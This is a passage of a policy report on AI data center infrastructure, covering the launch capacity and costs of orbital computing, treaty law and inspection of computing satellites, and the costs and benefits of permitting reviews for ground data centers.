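In 2026, the FAA proposed waiving 13 environmental laws, including NEPA, the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act, for commercial launches and reentries. Earthjustice (2026) argues that this would exceed the FAA's powers under the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. If the FAA adopts the rule, NEPA would no longer require either agency to study the pollution from Starmind's launches, and SpaceX could more easily get permission for thousands of flights.

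### What 145 launches a year could carry

At 150 tonnes per flight, 145 Starship launches a year could carry 21,750 tonnes, which Forethought estimates is enough for only about 0.5 GW of computing. In one of its scenarios, 1,095 launches carry about 4 GW, or 3.65 MW each. At that rate, 145 launches would carry about 530 MW.

That is roughly 4,200 satellites of 125 kW each a year. At that rate, SpaceX would need about 24 years to launch 100,000 satellites, though its license allows only nine, and nearly 240 years to launch a million, which is close to Amazon's estimate. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX could never have either number in orbit at once, because the fleet would stop growing at about 21,000 satellites. Those would provide 2.6 GW, about twice the IT power of Colossus 2. SpaceX also needs some of the same launches for Starlink and NASA's Moon program.

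SpaceX has told investors that it wants to add 100 GW of orbital computing a year, which it says would take thousands of launches. At Forethought's figure of 3.65 MW per launch, it would take about 27,000. To need fewer than 10,000, SpaceX would have to carry more than 10 MW per launch, with lighter satellites or a larger rocket. Even at 10 MW per launch, the 145 launches would carry only 1.45 GW a year.

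### The cost of computing in orbit

Orbit's main economic attraction is energy. A solar panel in the right orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and it needs few batteries because it is almost always in sunlight. Forethought compared the cost of 1 GW of AI computing on the ground and in orbit over five years, the assumed life of a satellite, and spread the cost of ground buildings and power equipment over 20 years. Computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in every scenario, and the last column shows the cost without it.

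| Scenario | Total | Without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Ground, off-grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
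| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Orbital and ground data centers would cost roughly the same if launch cost about $100 per kilogram, compared with about $1,500 today. Even at $50, and with much lighter equipment, an orbital data center would save only 19% over a grid-connected site, because computing hardware makes up most of the cost in both places.

Reaching $100 per kilogram depends on reusing the whole rocket. Forethought assumes that a Starship costs $90 million to build. If both stages flew ten times, construction would cost $9 million per flight, and operations would add $5 million. Spread over 150,000 kg, that $14 million comes to about $93 per kilogram. If SpaceX could reuse only the booster, the cost would be about $228 per kilogram.

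When Forethought published its study in May 2026, SpaceX had reflown a booster but had never recovered an upper stage for reuse. It has since caught a returning upper stage at its launch tower in Texas, though the booster exploded on the same mission, according to the L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites*. Catching an upper stage is an important step, but the $100 estimate depends on SpaceX flying each one about ten times without expensive repairs.

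Canales, who used to work at Viasat, reviewed four independent cost models and found that computing in orbit would cost between one and a half and more than three times as much as on the ground. Launch prices could explain much of the difference. At 3.65 MW per 150-tonne flight, a 1 GW data center would weigh about 41,000 tonnes. Raising the launch price from $100 to $1,500 per kilogram would therefore add about $57 billion to Forethought's $35.0 billion estimate, bringing the total to $92 billion, or 2.5 times the cost of a grid-connected site. At today's prices, orbit can't be a cheaper place for ordinary AI computing, but those prices are a poor guide to what it would cost if SpaceX can fly each rocket dozens of times.

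Cooling is a smaller uncertainty, but it could still decide whether orbit or the grid is cheaper. GAO names heat and collisions as major challenges. Forethought thinks new radiators could remove about 175 watts of heat per kilogram, compared with 13 on the International Space Station, and would make up 2 to 5% of total costs. No one has flown such radiators at the necessary scale. If they performed no better than the station's, Forethought estimates they would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100, which exceeds orbit's $2.6 billion advantage over the grid.

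SpaceX has itself warned investors that orbital data centers rely on unproven technology and may not be commercially viable, according to Daily Sabah.

### Failed chips and slow links

Technicians can replace failed chips on the ground but not in orbit, where the solar panels and radiators that supported a failed chip go partly to waste. Forethought assumes that 9% of computing capacity fails each year, based on Meta's experience with a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips. At that rate, 62% would still work after five years (0.91⁵), a loss of 38%, so the cost estimates add 38% to spending on launch and equipment other than chips. The true rate could be lower, because orbit has no dust or humidity, or higher, because radiation damages electronics.

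Chips training a large model must constantly exchange results, and today's commercial laser links between satellites are far too slow for that, carrying 1 to 100 gigabits per second over thousands of kilometers. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 satellites if each carried a 72-chip rack. In Project Suncatcher, Google proposes flying satellites within about a kilometer of each other, where links might carry 1 to 2 terabits per second, but the satellites would have to hold a very precise formation. Starcloud has proposed docking 40 MW modules to a central structure instead, which would require assembly in space on a scale that no one has attempted.

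Serving finished models is much easier than training them, because one rack can answer a user's question on its own. Early orbital data centers are therefore more likely to compete with ground sites that serve chatbots than with the largest training clusters.

### How soon orbit could matter

SpaceX said in the filing for its 2026 stock market listing that it expected to begin deploying computing satellites as early as 2028. Forethought describes a slow and a fast path after that.

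In the slow scenario, SpaceX does not master rapid reuse until mid-2030. By 2031, it has 18 Starships that each fly every six days, which allows 1,095 launches that year and puts about 4 GW of computing in orbit. In the fast scenario, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse in 2027, has at least 48 Starships by early 2028 and makes more than 10,000 launches a year. Up to 100 GW could be operating in orbit by the end of 2030. Forecasts cited by Forethought suggest companies could build around 100 GW of data centers on the ground by 2030.

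The fast scenario looks unlikely after the booster loss because SpaceX would have about a year to make both stages routinely reusable. It would also require around 70 times as many launches a year as current approvals allow, and even the slow scenario would require more than seven times as many.

Forethought expects orbit to hold little of the world's AI computing before 2030, but thinks it could receive much or even most new capacity during the 2030s, unless AI transforms the economy first. On present evidence, Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. Orbit is not yet an alternative to a delayed grid connection for a builder choosing a site in 2026. A 300 MW project would use more than half of a year's permitted Starship launches, even if SpaceX had the satellites ready.

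## Jurisdiction, liability and inspection in orbit

No country owns any part of orbit, but a government must supervise every company that operates there. Three treaties from the 1960s and 1970s (United Nations, 2002) set out which countries have authority over a satellite and which pay for the damage it does. They give no country the right to inspect another's satellite in orbit.

### The treaty rules

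The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains the basic rules.

| Article | Rule | Effect on a computing satellite |
|---|---|---|
| II | No state can claim sovereignty over outer space | A country gains no authority over a satellite because it passes overhead |
| VI | The "appropriate" state must authorize and continually supervise a company's activities | A company needs a government's permission, and that government must keep watching it |
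| VIII | The state of registry keeps jurisdiction and control | American law can apply to a satellite on the American register |
| IX | A state that expects harmful interference can request consultations | Other countries can ask for talks about a constellation but cannot veto it |
| XII | States may visit each other's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies | No such right covers satellites in Earth orbit |

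The Liability Convention of 1972 makes a satellite's "launching states" pay for damage it causes. These are the countries that launch the satellite, procure its launch, or provide the territory or facility for it. If several countries qualify, the victim's government can claim the full amount from any of them. A launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault, but it pays for a collision in space only if it or its company was to blame. Fault could be very hard to prove if two satellites that steer themselves collide.

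Only governments can bring claims under the convention, and they usually must do so within a year of the damage. If talks fail, a three-member commission decides the claim, but its decision is binding only if both sides have agreed that it will be. The convention doesn't cover a launching state's own citizens, so an American whose house was hit by part of a US satellite would have to rely on US law. Mondaq's *Navigating the Challenges of Data Center Growth* notes that governments have rarely used these rules. The best-known claim came after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite crashed in Canada in 1978, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

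The convention defines damage as death, injury or loss of property. *In orbit* (Lupi and de Sá e Frade, 2026) says the convention was not designed for the losses that customers of an orbital data center are most likely to suffer, such as leaked data or interrupted service. A hospital that lost its records when a satellite failed would depend on its contract with the operator for compensation.

Under the Registration Convention of 1975, a launching state must enter a satellite in its own register and report its launch, orbit and "general function" to the United Nations. An entry could therefore describe a satellite's function as computing without mentioning its chips or customers.

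### Is orbit a legal vacuum?

Vishal Sharma, an AI governance advocate, argues in *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (JURIST, 2026) that no audit or subpoena will reach computers in orbit, which he calls "Legal Ghost Ships." *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) argues that no legal framework settles who owns data in orbit, and asks whether it might belong to a company's investors.

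Both arguments go too far. The CLOUD Act already applies to data that American providers store abroad, and it makes no exception for space. Shareholders, for their part, do not own the data a company holds. The Gulf funds that LaRivee and Petit cite reportedly bought $15 billion to $17 billion of SpaceX shares when it went public, which is less than 1% of a company then valued at almost $1.8 trillion.

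Sharma is right that the treaties leave important questions open. He assigns the duty of supervision to the launching state, but Article VI gives it to the "appropriate" state without defining the word. The operator's home country and the state of registry could each expect the other to supervise. The treaty also doesn't define "continuing supervision", so a government might think reading two reports a year is enough. According to Power Magazine, no binding treaty rule limits the number of satellites in an orbital band.

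### One satellite and three countries

Suppose an American company launches a computing satellite from New Zealand, and New Zealand registers it. The satellite runs a chatbot that the company sells to people in France.

| Type of law | Whose rules apply | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | The EU's, because the company serves people in France; New Zealand could also apply its own | France's data protection authority, most easily if the company has money or staff in the EU |
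| AI law | The EU AI Act, because the company offers the model in the EU; American state laws for large developers | EU and French authorities; American states |
| Export controls | American rules on the chips; New Zealand's rules on goods leaving its territory | BIS, which can penalize the company and refuse it more chips |
| Court orders | New Zealand's over the satellite, America's over the company, France's over its business there | American courts most easily, because the company's managers and control center are in the US |

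New Zealand has the clearest legal claim to the satellite but perhaps the least practical control over it, because its officials cannot visit the satellite and the people who send it commands are in the United States. If New Zealand ordered a shutdown and the company refused, New Zealand would probably need the US government's help to enforce the order.

*Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?* (Giannoni-Crystal, 2026) describes four ways the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, could apply in orbit. It applies if a company processes data as part of the activities of an office or other stable presence in the EU, offers goods or services to people there, or monitors their behavior. It might also apply if an EU country registered the satellite, though the EU's highest court has not ruled on this.

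Enforcement is harder. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek, which had no presence in the EU, to suspend its service. App stores removed the app, but people in Italy could still use the website. Giannoni-Crystal expects regulators to have more success with orbital data centers in the near future, because operators will still have ground stations, property or customers in some country.

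A satellite in low orbit should rarely go 72 hours without contacting the ground, because it circles Earth about every 90 minutes and can also send messages through other satellites. Loring (2026), in *When Satellites Think for Themselves*, worries that such a gap could make a company miss the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, but the 72 hours begin only when the company learns of the breach. Loring also writes that China and Russia claim authority over satellites as they pass overhead, but nothing in the Outer Space Treaty supports such a claim.

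A government can also have jurisdiction and decline to use it. The FCC treated space operations as entirely outside US jurisdiction when it proposed exempting satellites from environmental review, according to Morgan Lewis' *For Orbital Data Centers, NEPA Could Be the Next Frontier* (2026). Yet under Article VIII, the United States keeps jurisdiction over every satellite on its register. Even if environmental law depends on where the harm occurs, as the FCC could argue, some of the metal from satellites that burn up on reentry will end up in the air above the United States.

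### Will companies choose lenient registries?

Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register much of the world's merchant fleet, mostly for foreign owners. Small countries compete for registration fees by offering low taxes and light rules. *Space-based Data Centers*, from a technology trade group's Disruptive Competition Project, warns that satellite operators might also seek such "flags of convenience" and asks Congress to prevent it.

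Buying a foreign registration is harder for a satellite than for a ship. Only a launching state can register a satellite, so a country without a launch site would have to help procure the launch to qualify. It would then have unlimited liability for any damage the satellite did on the ground. Registration fees alone would hardly justify that risk, though a country might accept it if the operator bought enough insurance.

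The company would also need a rocket. The United States carried out 217 of the world's 329 commercial launches in 2025, or 66%, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Space Dominance* (2026). *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) points out that even Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon, use SpaceX's rockets. The United States could refuse to license a launch if it didn't trust the registry the operator had chosen.

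Countries can also control access to their customers. Lupi and de Sá e Frade describe a draft EU Space Act that would let companies provide "space-based data" in the EU only if it came from satellites in an EU register. The draft defines such data as any data received from outer space, but it is still changing, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's answers would count. The operator's home country also keeps its authority over the company, wherever the satellite is registered.

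These controls would weaken if more countries built large reusable rockets or if laser links between satellites replaced many ground stations. For now, a more likely problem is that the main launching country will be lenient. SpaceX has little reason to register its satellites in another country because the FCC has licensed Starmind without an environmental review.

### The digital flag state

Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the orbital data center developer Aetherflux, proposes a "digital flag state" in Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026). Regulators would treat a US-licensed satellite as American soil for data privacy and export control. Other countries' data laws would apply only where data entered or left a ground station, and flying over a country would have no legal effect. To qualify, an operator would have to prove cryptographically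 that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

A bank could then send data to an American satellite without worrying that it had exported the data to every country on the satellite's path. But the Outer Space Treaty already gives those countries no authority over a satellite passing overhead, so the proposal is partly unnecessary. Its larger effect would be to deny the customer's own country authority over the data while it was in orbit, which would make registering satellites in a lenient country more valuable. France would also have no obligation to accept the proposal, since the GDPR protects people in France wherever a company processes their data.

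The proposal could also open a gap in American export controls. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers chips outside the United States. If an American satellite counted as American soil, a supplier might not need a license under that rule to rent the satellite's chips to a Chinese company.

Loring would instead give the main authority to the country where the operator is incorporated and does most of its business. That country could enforce the rules more easily, because it can usually reach the operator's managers and money.

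### American plans to authorize new activities

The United States licenses launches, radio use and satellites that photograph Earth, but has no specific license for computing in orbit. In July 2026, the FCC created a category for unusual spacecraft. It covers those with changing or unpredictable paths and those far from Earth, according to National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 5)*. A data center in a regular orbit may stay under the ordinary satellite rules.

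The Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce has proposed a certification for new kinds of space activity. Agencies would jointly review a mission's effects on national security, foreign policy and treaty obligations, normally within 120 days and at most 180, according to ExecutiveGov's *Office of Space Commerce Picks 4 for Certification Pilot*. In November 2026, the office chose four companies from nearly 40 applicants to help test the application form. Starcloud is one of the four, and the office plans to adapt the form for orbital data centers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Commerce Office Picks 4 Firms for Certification Pilot* (2026).

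Certification would be optional and would leave the existing licenses in place. Swope (2026), in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?*, warns that certification could add to the paperwork it is meant to reduce. It may also do little for oversight, because a company that wanted to avoid questions about its customers could just not apply. A single decision before launch also would not satisfy the duty of continuing supervision.

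### How to inspect a computing satellite

The best time to inspect a satellite is before launch, when inspectors can count the chips, test the laser links and record the public keys they will need to check signed messages later. They could open a random sample rather than every satellite. If an operator had altered 1% of a large fleet, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered satellite about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

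Some kinds of cheating are harder after launch. On the ground, an operator could add chips or faster cables after the inspectors left, but nobody can easily do so in orbit. Laser links that were too slow for large training runs at launch would stay too slow.

After launch, inspectors could track a satellite's power use and temperature through telemetry, the measurements it sends to the ground. They would need sealed sensors or signed data, since the operator could otherwise falsify the readings. Loring also recommends remote attestation, in which a chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key. This can show that a satellite is running approved software, but not whether someone is using that software to train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

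Other countries can track a satellite's orbit by telescope and radar, and estimate its maximum power from the size of its solar panels. Infrared measurements could give a rough idea of how heavily its computers are being used. Outsiders still could not identify the customer or the model, and encryption would hide the contents of any radio signal they intercepted.

A spacecraft could approach a satellite to inspect it more closely, but the satellite's owner might mistake the approach for an attack. China's Shijian-21 has already docked with another satellite and moved it to a different orbit, according to *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a study by NSDPI, a national security institute at the University of Virginia.

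### Protection from theft and exposure to attack

AI developers worry that spies or employees will steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the finished model. A satellite has no staff and no ports that a visitor could plug into, which removes two of the hardest threats to guard against. Forethought concludes that data in orbit would be harder to steal but the computers would be easier to destroy.

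Orbit gives incomplete protection from theft because hackers can attack the ground stations, the control center or the factory. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of Viasat modems across Europe through the company's ground systems. Satellite operators often leave out encryption or onboard monitoring because of the cost, according to a US cybersecurity agency report described by ExecutiveGov. More importantly, developers will probably keep training their largest models on the ground, where a thief could steal the weights before anyone sent a copy to orbit.

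Satellites follow predictable paths and cannot be hidden. A missile that can destroy one costs tens of millions of dollars, while a 125 kW computing satellite would cost about $4.4 million by Forethought's middle estimate, so shooting down a large constellation one satellite at a time would be a poor use of money. But debris from a strike could damage many satellites in the same orbital band, and a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many at once. A country with few satellites of its own would have less to lose from either.

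Jamming a satellite's signals is cheaper than destroying the satellite and leaves no debris. In 2026, Iran blocked more than 80% of Starlink's data packets at times. SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10% in some areas but did not fully restore service. A jammed computing satellite could keep working, but customers in the affected area might not receive its results.

NSDPI points out that a constellation would survive an attack better than a single large station, because the remaining satellites could take over the work of those lost. The constellation could also survive a war that damaged data centers or power grids on the ground.

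### China's computing satellites

China launched the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2025 and plans more than 2,000. The satellites have run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to NSDPI, each planned satellite will perform over 700 trillion operations per second. If these are 8-bit operations, the first 12 satellites together match about four H100 chips, and 2,000 would match about 700, which would fill ten racks on the ground and is tiny by the standards of AI data centers.

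Its main advantage is that it can process images in orbit and send down only the important parts. NSDPI describes this as part of a military strategy, citing China's many idle data centers on the ground and its agreements for 18 ground stations abroad. Fast image analysis would be useful to an army. NSDPI also links the satellites to jamming and cyberattacks, but the public figures for the constellation provide little evidence of that.

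The treaties give other countries little power over these satellites. China supervises its own operators, and the United States cannot use launch licenses as leverage because China has its own rockets. American controls on chip exports still matter, but the satellites need few chips.

### Countries without launch capacity

Most countries cannot launch satellites and have no vote when the FCC licenses a constellation that will pass over them. The Space Review's *Space race or space divide* calls for a moratorium on large orbital data centers until an international framework gives developing countries a say. It reports over 24,000 tracked objects in low orbit by 2025, 76% more than in 2019. Countries that launch their first satellites later may have to pay more to avoid collisions in orbits that others have already filled.

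A country that rented orbital computers could also lose access to them suddenly, as buyers of satellite images did during the war with Iran, when companies stopped selling images of the region under pressure from the US government. American chips in a data center on the country's own territory would at least keep working if the United States stopped selling it new ones.

A moratorium would need the consent of the United States and China, which both see orbital computing as strategically important. Countries without rockets have more control on their own territory, where they can refuse to license ground stations or restrict the sale of services. If a small country did this alone, it would give up access to the service and the operator would lose little, so a group of countries with many customers would have a better chance of winning inspection rights or guaranteed access.

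## How much time oversight costs and what it buys

Most American data centers that open late appear to be waiting for power, equipment or workers, not for a permit. Permits and local opposition still end some large projects. In Virginia, a flawed public notice for one hearing led to the collapse of what would have been the world's largest data center campus. A review costs a builder nothing if it ends well before the power arrives, but it can cost billions of dollars if it leaves finished computers idle.

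### What holds projects up

The broadest measurements combine all causes of delay. Latitude Media (2026), citing the research company Sightline Climate, reports that 26% of 110 large data centers due to open in 2025 were late. Companies planned about 140 projects worldwide for 2026, totaling at least 16 GW. Sightline Climate (2026) expected 30 to 50% of that capacity not to open that year.

Even 50% may have been too low. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that only 5 GW was under construction early in the year, and large data centers usually take 12 to 18 months to build. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) says the energy research firm Currence published the same figures in July. The two reports probably use the same data, since their totals match so closely.

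No public dataset appears to divide these delays by cause, but there are partial measurements of most causes.

**Permits.** The consultancy Rystad Energy expects the United States to add 121 GW of data center capacity from 2027 to 2030, out of 300 GW announced. Only 16% of that 121 GW still needs approval, according to its *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). Slow construction has already pushed nearly a third of the capacity expected for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. The 16% may understate the effect of permits because the forecast leaves out projects that Rystad thinks will fail, some of which may fail for lack of approval.

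In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT paused approvals for new large connections in August 2026, and the state's environmental regulator stopped issuing data center permits in September. The regulator resumed issuing permits on November 17, but Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new pause from January 19, 2027. Rystad estimates that a pause lasting until September would delay about 3 GW, or 2.5% of the national forecast, and that another year would delay more than 10 GW. It still expects most of that capacity to open by the end of 2030.

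**Grid connections.** Developers have asked American utilities to connect 1,066 GW of data centers, equal to about 83% of the country's large-scale generating capacity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities to commit to about 28% of the requested amount, according to TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*. Many requests are duplicates, so the size of the queue is a poor guide to how long a serious builder will wait. As an earlier section noted, grid infrastructure typically takes several years longer to build than a data center.

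Many developers plan to avoid that wait if they can. In a Bloom Energy survey, more than six in ten said they would find their own power if the grid was unavailable, according to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. Bloom sells on-site power systems, so it benefits from that finding.

**Turbines and other equipment.** Forethought describes manufacturing backlogs of several years for gas turbines. On-site power also needs fuel, and supplying it can require regulators' approval. The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* reports that Oracle issued a notice to protect itself financially from the delay or cancellation of Project Jupiter in New Mexico after state regulators blocked a gas pipeline to the site. A dataset could list such a delay under permits, power or equipment.

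**Labor and finance.** *Tech companies need more data centers*, an article by the crane and rigging company ProLift, cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz that the construction industry is short of about 439,000 skilled workers. Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand their Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2.0 GW after long negotiations over financing and the timing of utility work. First-time developers account for almost half of planned American capacity, according to The Week, and they may find it harder to raise money or hire experienced contractors.

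Memory for AI chips is scarce, but some investors now worry that companies will receive chips before they have anywhere to run them.

### The count of blocked projects

News reports often cite a figure of $98 billion for American data center projects that opposition blocked or delayed. It comes from Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* and covers 20 projects from late March to June 2025. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, a consulting firm that helps clients judge the political risks to large data centers. The firm profits from concern about opposition, which is a reason to check its method but not evidence that the count is wrong.

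Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, counts a project as "blocked" if local authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. A project is "delayed" if something has disrupted its original schedule and the developer is still seeking approval. Researchers find the cases in local news, government filings, petitions and social media.

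Data Center Watch's "delayed" and "blocked" categories are broad. A $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, counted as delayed even though the county had approved it, partly because it still needed a substation and power lines that residents might oppose. The company Tract withdrew a $14 billion project in Arizona in May 2024 and announced a similar one nearby three months later. Data Center Watch treats the second as a separate project, so the full $14 billion stayed in the blocked total and made up 78% of it.

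Later counts use different definitions, and other organizations have started their own.

| Period | Compiler | What it counts | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | – | $64 billion |
| Late March to June 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $152 billion or $156 billion |
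| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | About $64 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Heatmap | Canceled | – | About $130 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives both totals for 2025, and Fortune (2026) gives the number of projects. The 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

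Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, reports the number of projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026, as counted by Relae, a climate company. Relae had counted seven a year earlier. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, gives the value of the stopped projects, apparently from the same count. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports twice that value for the same three months, and says its total is probably too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their value.

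One project can change these totals a lot. The Digital Gateway in Virginia, worth $24.7 billion, made up over half of the "delayed" value in Data Center Watch's first report. Its last developer abandoned the project in July 2026, so if Heatmap counted it as a third-quarter cancellation, it made up almost a fifth of that quarter's total.

Opposition has clearly grown, but these counts don't show how many projects would have gone ahead without it. Data Center Watch found that two-thirds of the protested projects it tracked in the second quarter of 2025 were blocked or delayed, but it warns that blaming opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape". Many similar projects that nobody protested also fail or run late, so researchers would have to compare the two groups to estimate the effect of protest.

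A delay that follows a protest may have another cause. In Pennsylvania, more than a quarter of the 90-odd planned projects have stopped or been delayed after local opposition, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*. Sightline found that about the same share of projects worldwide were running late in 2025 for any reason, though the two figures measure different things.

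The dollar values also overstate what a builder loses. They are announced investments, often spread over many years, and a company that withdraws one of several competing proposals can spend the money at another site.

### The price of a day

A review delays a data center only by the time it adds beyond every other step. Its cost to the builder is therefore

C = V × max(0, R − P)

where V is the value of a day, R is the date the site could open given the review and any construction that must wait for it, and P is the date it could open if it had to wait only for everything else. If R comes before P, the cost is zero.

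Forethought estimates that 1 GW of AI computing needs $25.6 billion of computing equipment, which it assumes will last five years. Spread evenly, that is about $14 million a day ($25.6 billion ÷ 1,825 days). If a review kept a finished site closed for six months, the delay would cost about $2.6 billion in idle equipment.

For a 1 GW site on the example schedule from the first section, R is month 36. With a grid connection, P is month 48, so the review doesn't delay the opening. With gas turbines, P is month 30, so the review delays the opening by six months.

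Even then, the builder can avoid most of the $2.6 billion. It does not need to take delivery of chips until the building is nearly ready, and a company with several sites can install them elsewhere. The cost of having money tied up in land, buildings and power equipment is harder to avoid. Everything except computing hardware costs about $14 billion per gigawatt, according to Epoch AI's figures. The table uses an assumed cost of 8% a year for this money.

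| What the builder has paid for when the delay begins | Cost per day for 1 GW | Cost of six months |
|---|---|---|
| Land and design, assumed to cost $500 million | $0.1 million | $20 million |
| Finished buildings and power equipment | $3 million | $560 million |
| Computing equipment that sits idle, counted alone | $14 million | $2.6 billion |
| Anything, if power will arrive later than the approval | 0 | 0 |

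The timing of a review matters as much as its length. A six-month review before construction costs less than 1% as much as the same review while chips sit idle on site. According to The Week, Google had to stop work on two data centers in Finland after a local outcry prompted an environmental review. An earlier review would probably have been much cheaper.

These figures leave out lost sales. At the rate assumed earlier of $2 per hour for an H100, a gigawatt of fully rented chips would bring in about $34 million a day before electricity and other costs. Delay only postpones much of that income, but a developer racing competitors to train a new model may value a day at more than any of these numbers.

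### What a review can prevent

The benefits are harder to express per day, because nobody measures the harm that a good review often prevents. Some cases without such a review give an idea of that harm. Tom's Hardware describes a data center project that used 29 million gallons of water (110 million liters) in 15 months, or about 240,000 liters a day, before low water pressure alerted its neighbors. A water study before approval would have given the local utility a chance to strengthen its pipes or refuse the supply.

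Financial conditions can protect other customers without slowing a builder that can pay. Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began requiring data centers to sign contracts with credit obligations and payments for shortfalls. The demand it considered highly probable then fell from 18 GW to about 11 GW, according to TechRadar. Exelon did not change its $41 billion spending plan, so its customers may not have saved anything yet.

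Virginia will go further in January 2027, when large users will have to commit for 14 years and post security of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. The maximum for a 300 MW site would be $450 million, more than enough to cover the $100 million of unused grid upgrades left by the bankrupt builder in the earlier example. Rystad expects such rules to have a more lasting effect than permit pauses, mainly by driving out speculative projects.

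### The Digital Gateway

A careful process can also save time by producing an approval that survives in court. Prince William County, Virginia, learned this from the Digital Gateway, a plan by QTS and Compass Datacenters for 37 data centers on about 2,000 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park.

The county took its time on most of the project but moved faster on the last step. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) reports that the county began considering a change to its long-term land-use plan in 2021 and approved it in November 2022. In December 2023, after a 27-hour hearing, the county board voted 4 to 3 to rezone the land. The American Battlefield Trust, one of the groups that sued, says an outgoing board pushed the rezonings through just before some supporters' terms ended.

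A county judge declared the rezonings void in August 2025, and the Virginia Court of Appeals agreed on March 31, 2026. Potomac Local News' *Digital Gateway Projects Halted* reports that the county had violated state law and its own zoning ordinance in how it advertised the hearing. *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Williams Mullen, concludes that courts can overturn approvals for even very large projects when officials do not strictly follow the rules on notice, timing and access to documents.

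The county stopped defending the approval in April after spending over $1.7 million, and Compass dropped its appeal soon after, according to InsideNoVa's *Developers drop appeal of zoning decision on Digital Gateway project* (2026). QTS ended the project by withdrawing the last appeal at the start of July, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). Nearly 100 residents had agreed to sell their land to the developers, and one of them is suing QTS. The change to the long-term plan still stands, so another company could in principle apply to build there, but it would need a new hearing and vote.

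The developers lost about 930 days between the vote and the end of the project. Suppose advertising the hearing again would have taken 30 days. Assuming every day of delay is equally harmful, the extra month would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing in court by at least about 3.2 percentage points (30 ÷ 930).

That calculation holds only if the project would have won a properly advertised vote. A month's delay would have passed the decision to a new board, which might have refused. But a refusal in early 2024 would still have spared the county most of its legal bill and given the landowners an answer two years sooner. The government's approval of the Iver data center in England failed more quickly, also because officials had not completed a legal step.

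### Faster reviews and special compute zones

Governments can try to keep the benefits of review without letting it delay projects. The main ways to do this differ in when the public has the most influence.

| Design | Example | Best time for the public to object | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review for a class of projects | New York's generic study | While the state writes the study | It misses problems particular to one site |
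| Zones cleared in advance | The EU's proposed acceleration zones | When the government chooses the zone | Later builders face few questions |
| Deadlines for agencies | The US permitting law of December 2026 | A short comment period | Understaffed agencies do weak studies |
| Fast approval in return for conditions | The federal leases planned under Biden | When the government sets the terms | A later government drops or ignores them |

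A shared study saves the most time when many builders need similar answers. If it cut ten later reviews from 12 months to three, it would save officials and applicants a total of 90 months of work. Each site would open up to nine months earlier, but only if its review was the last thing delaying it. Builders that apply during the study have to wait for it, so the best time to start one is before builders begin applying.

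Deadlines are simpler to write, but they depend on adequate staffing. An agency with too few biologists can meet a shorter deadline by doing less analysis, which makes a legal challenge more likely to succeed unless the law also limits the courts' power to cancel a permit. The new federal law limits that power for NEPA claims. The Digital Gateway would still have failed under that law because the county had broken state and local rules.

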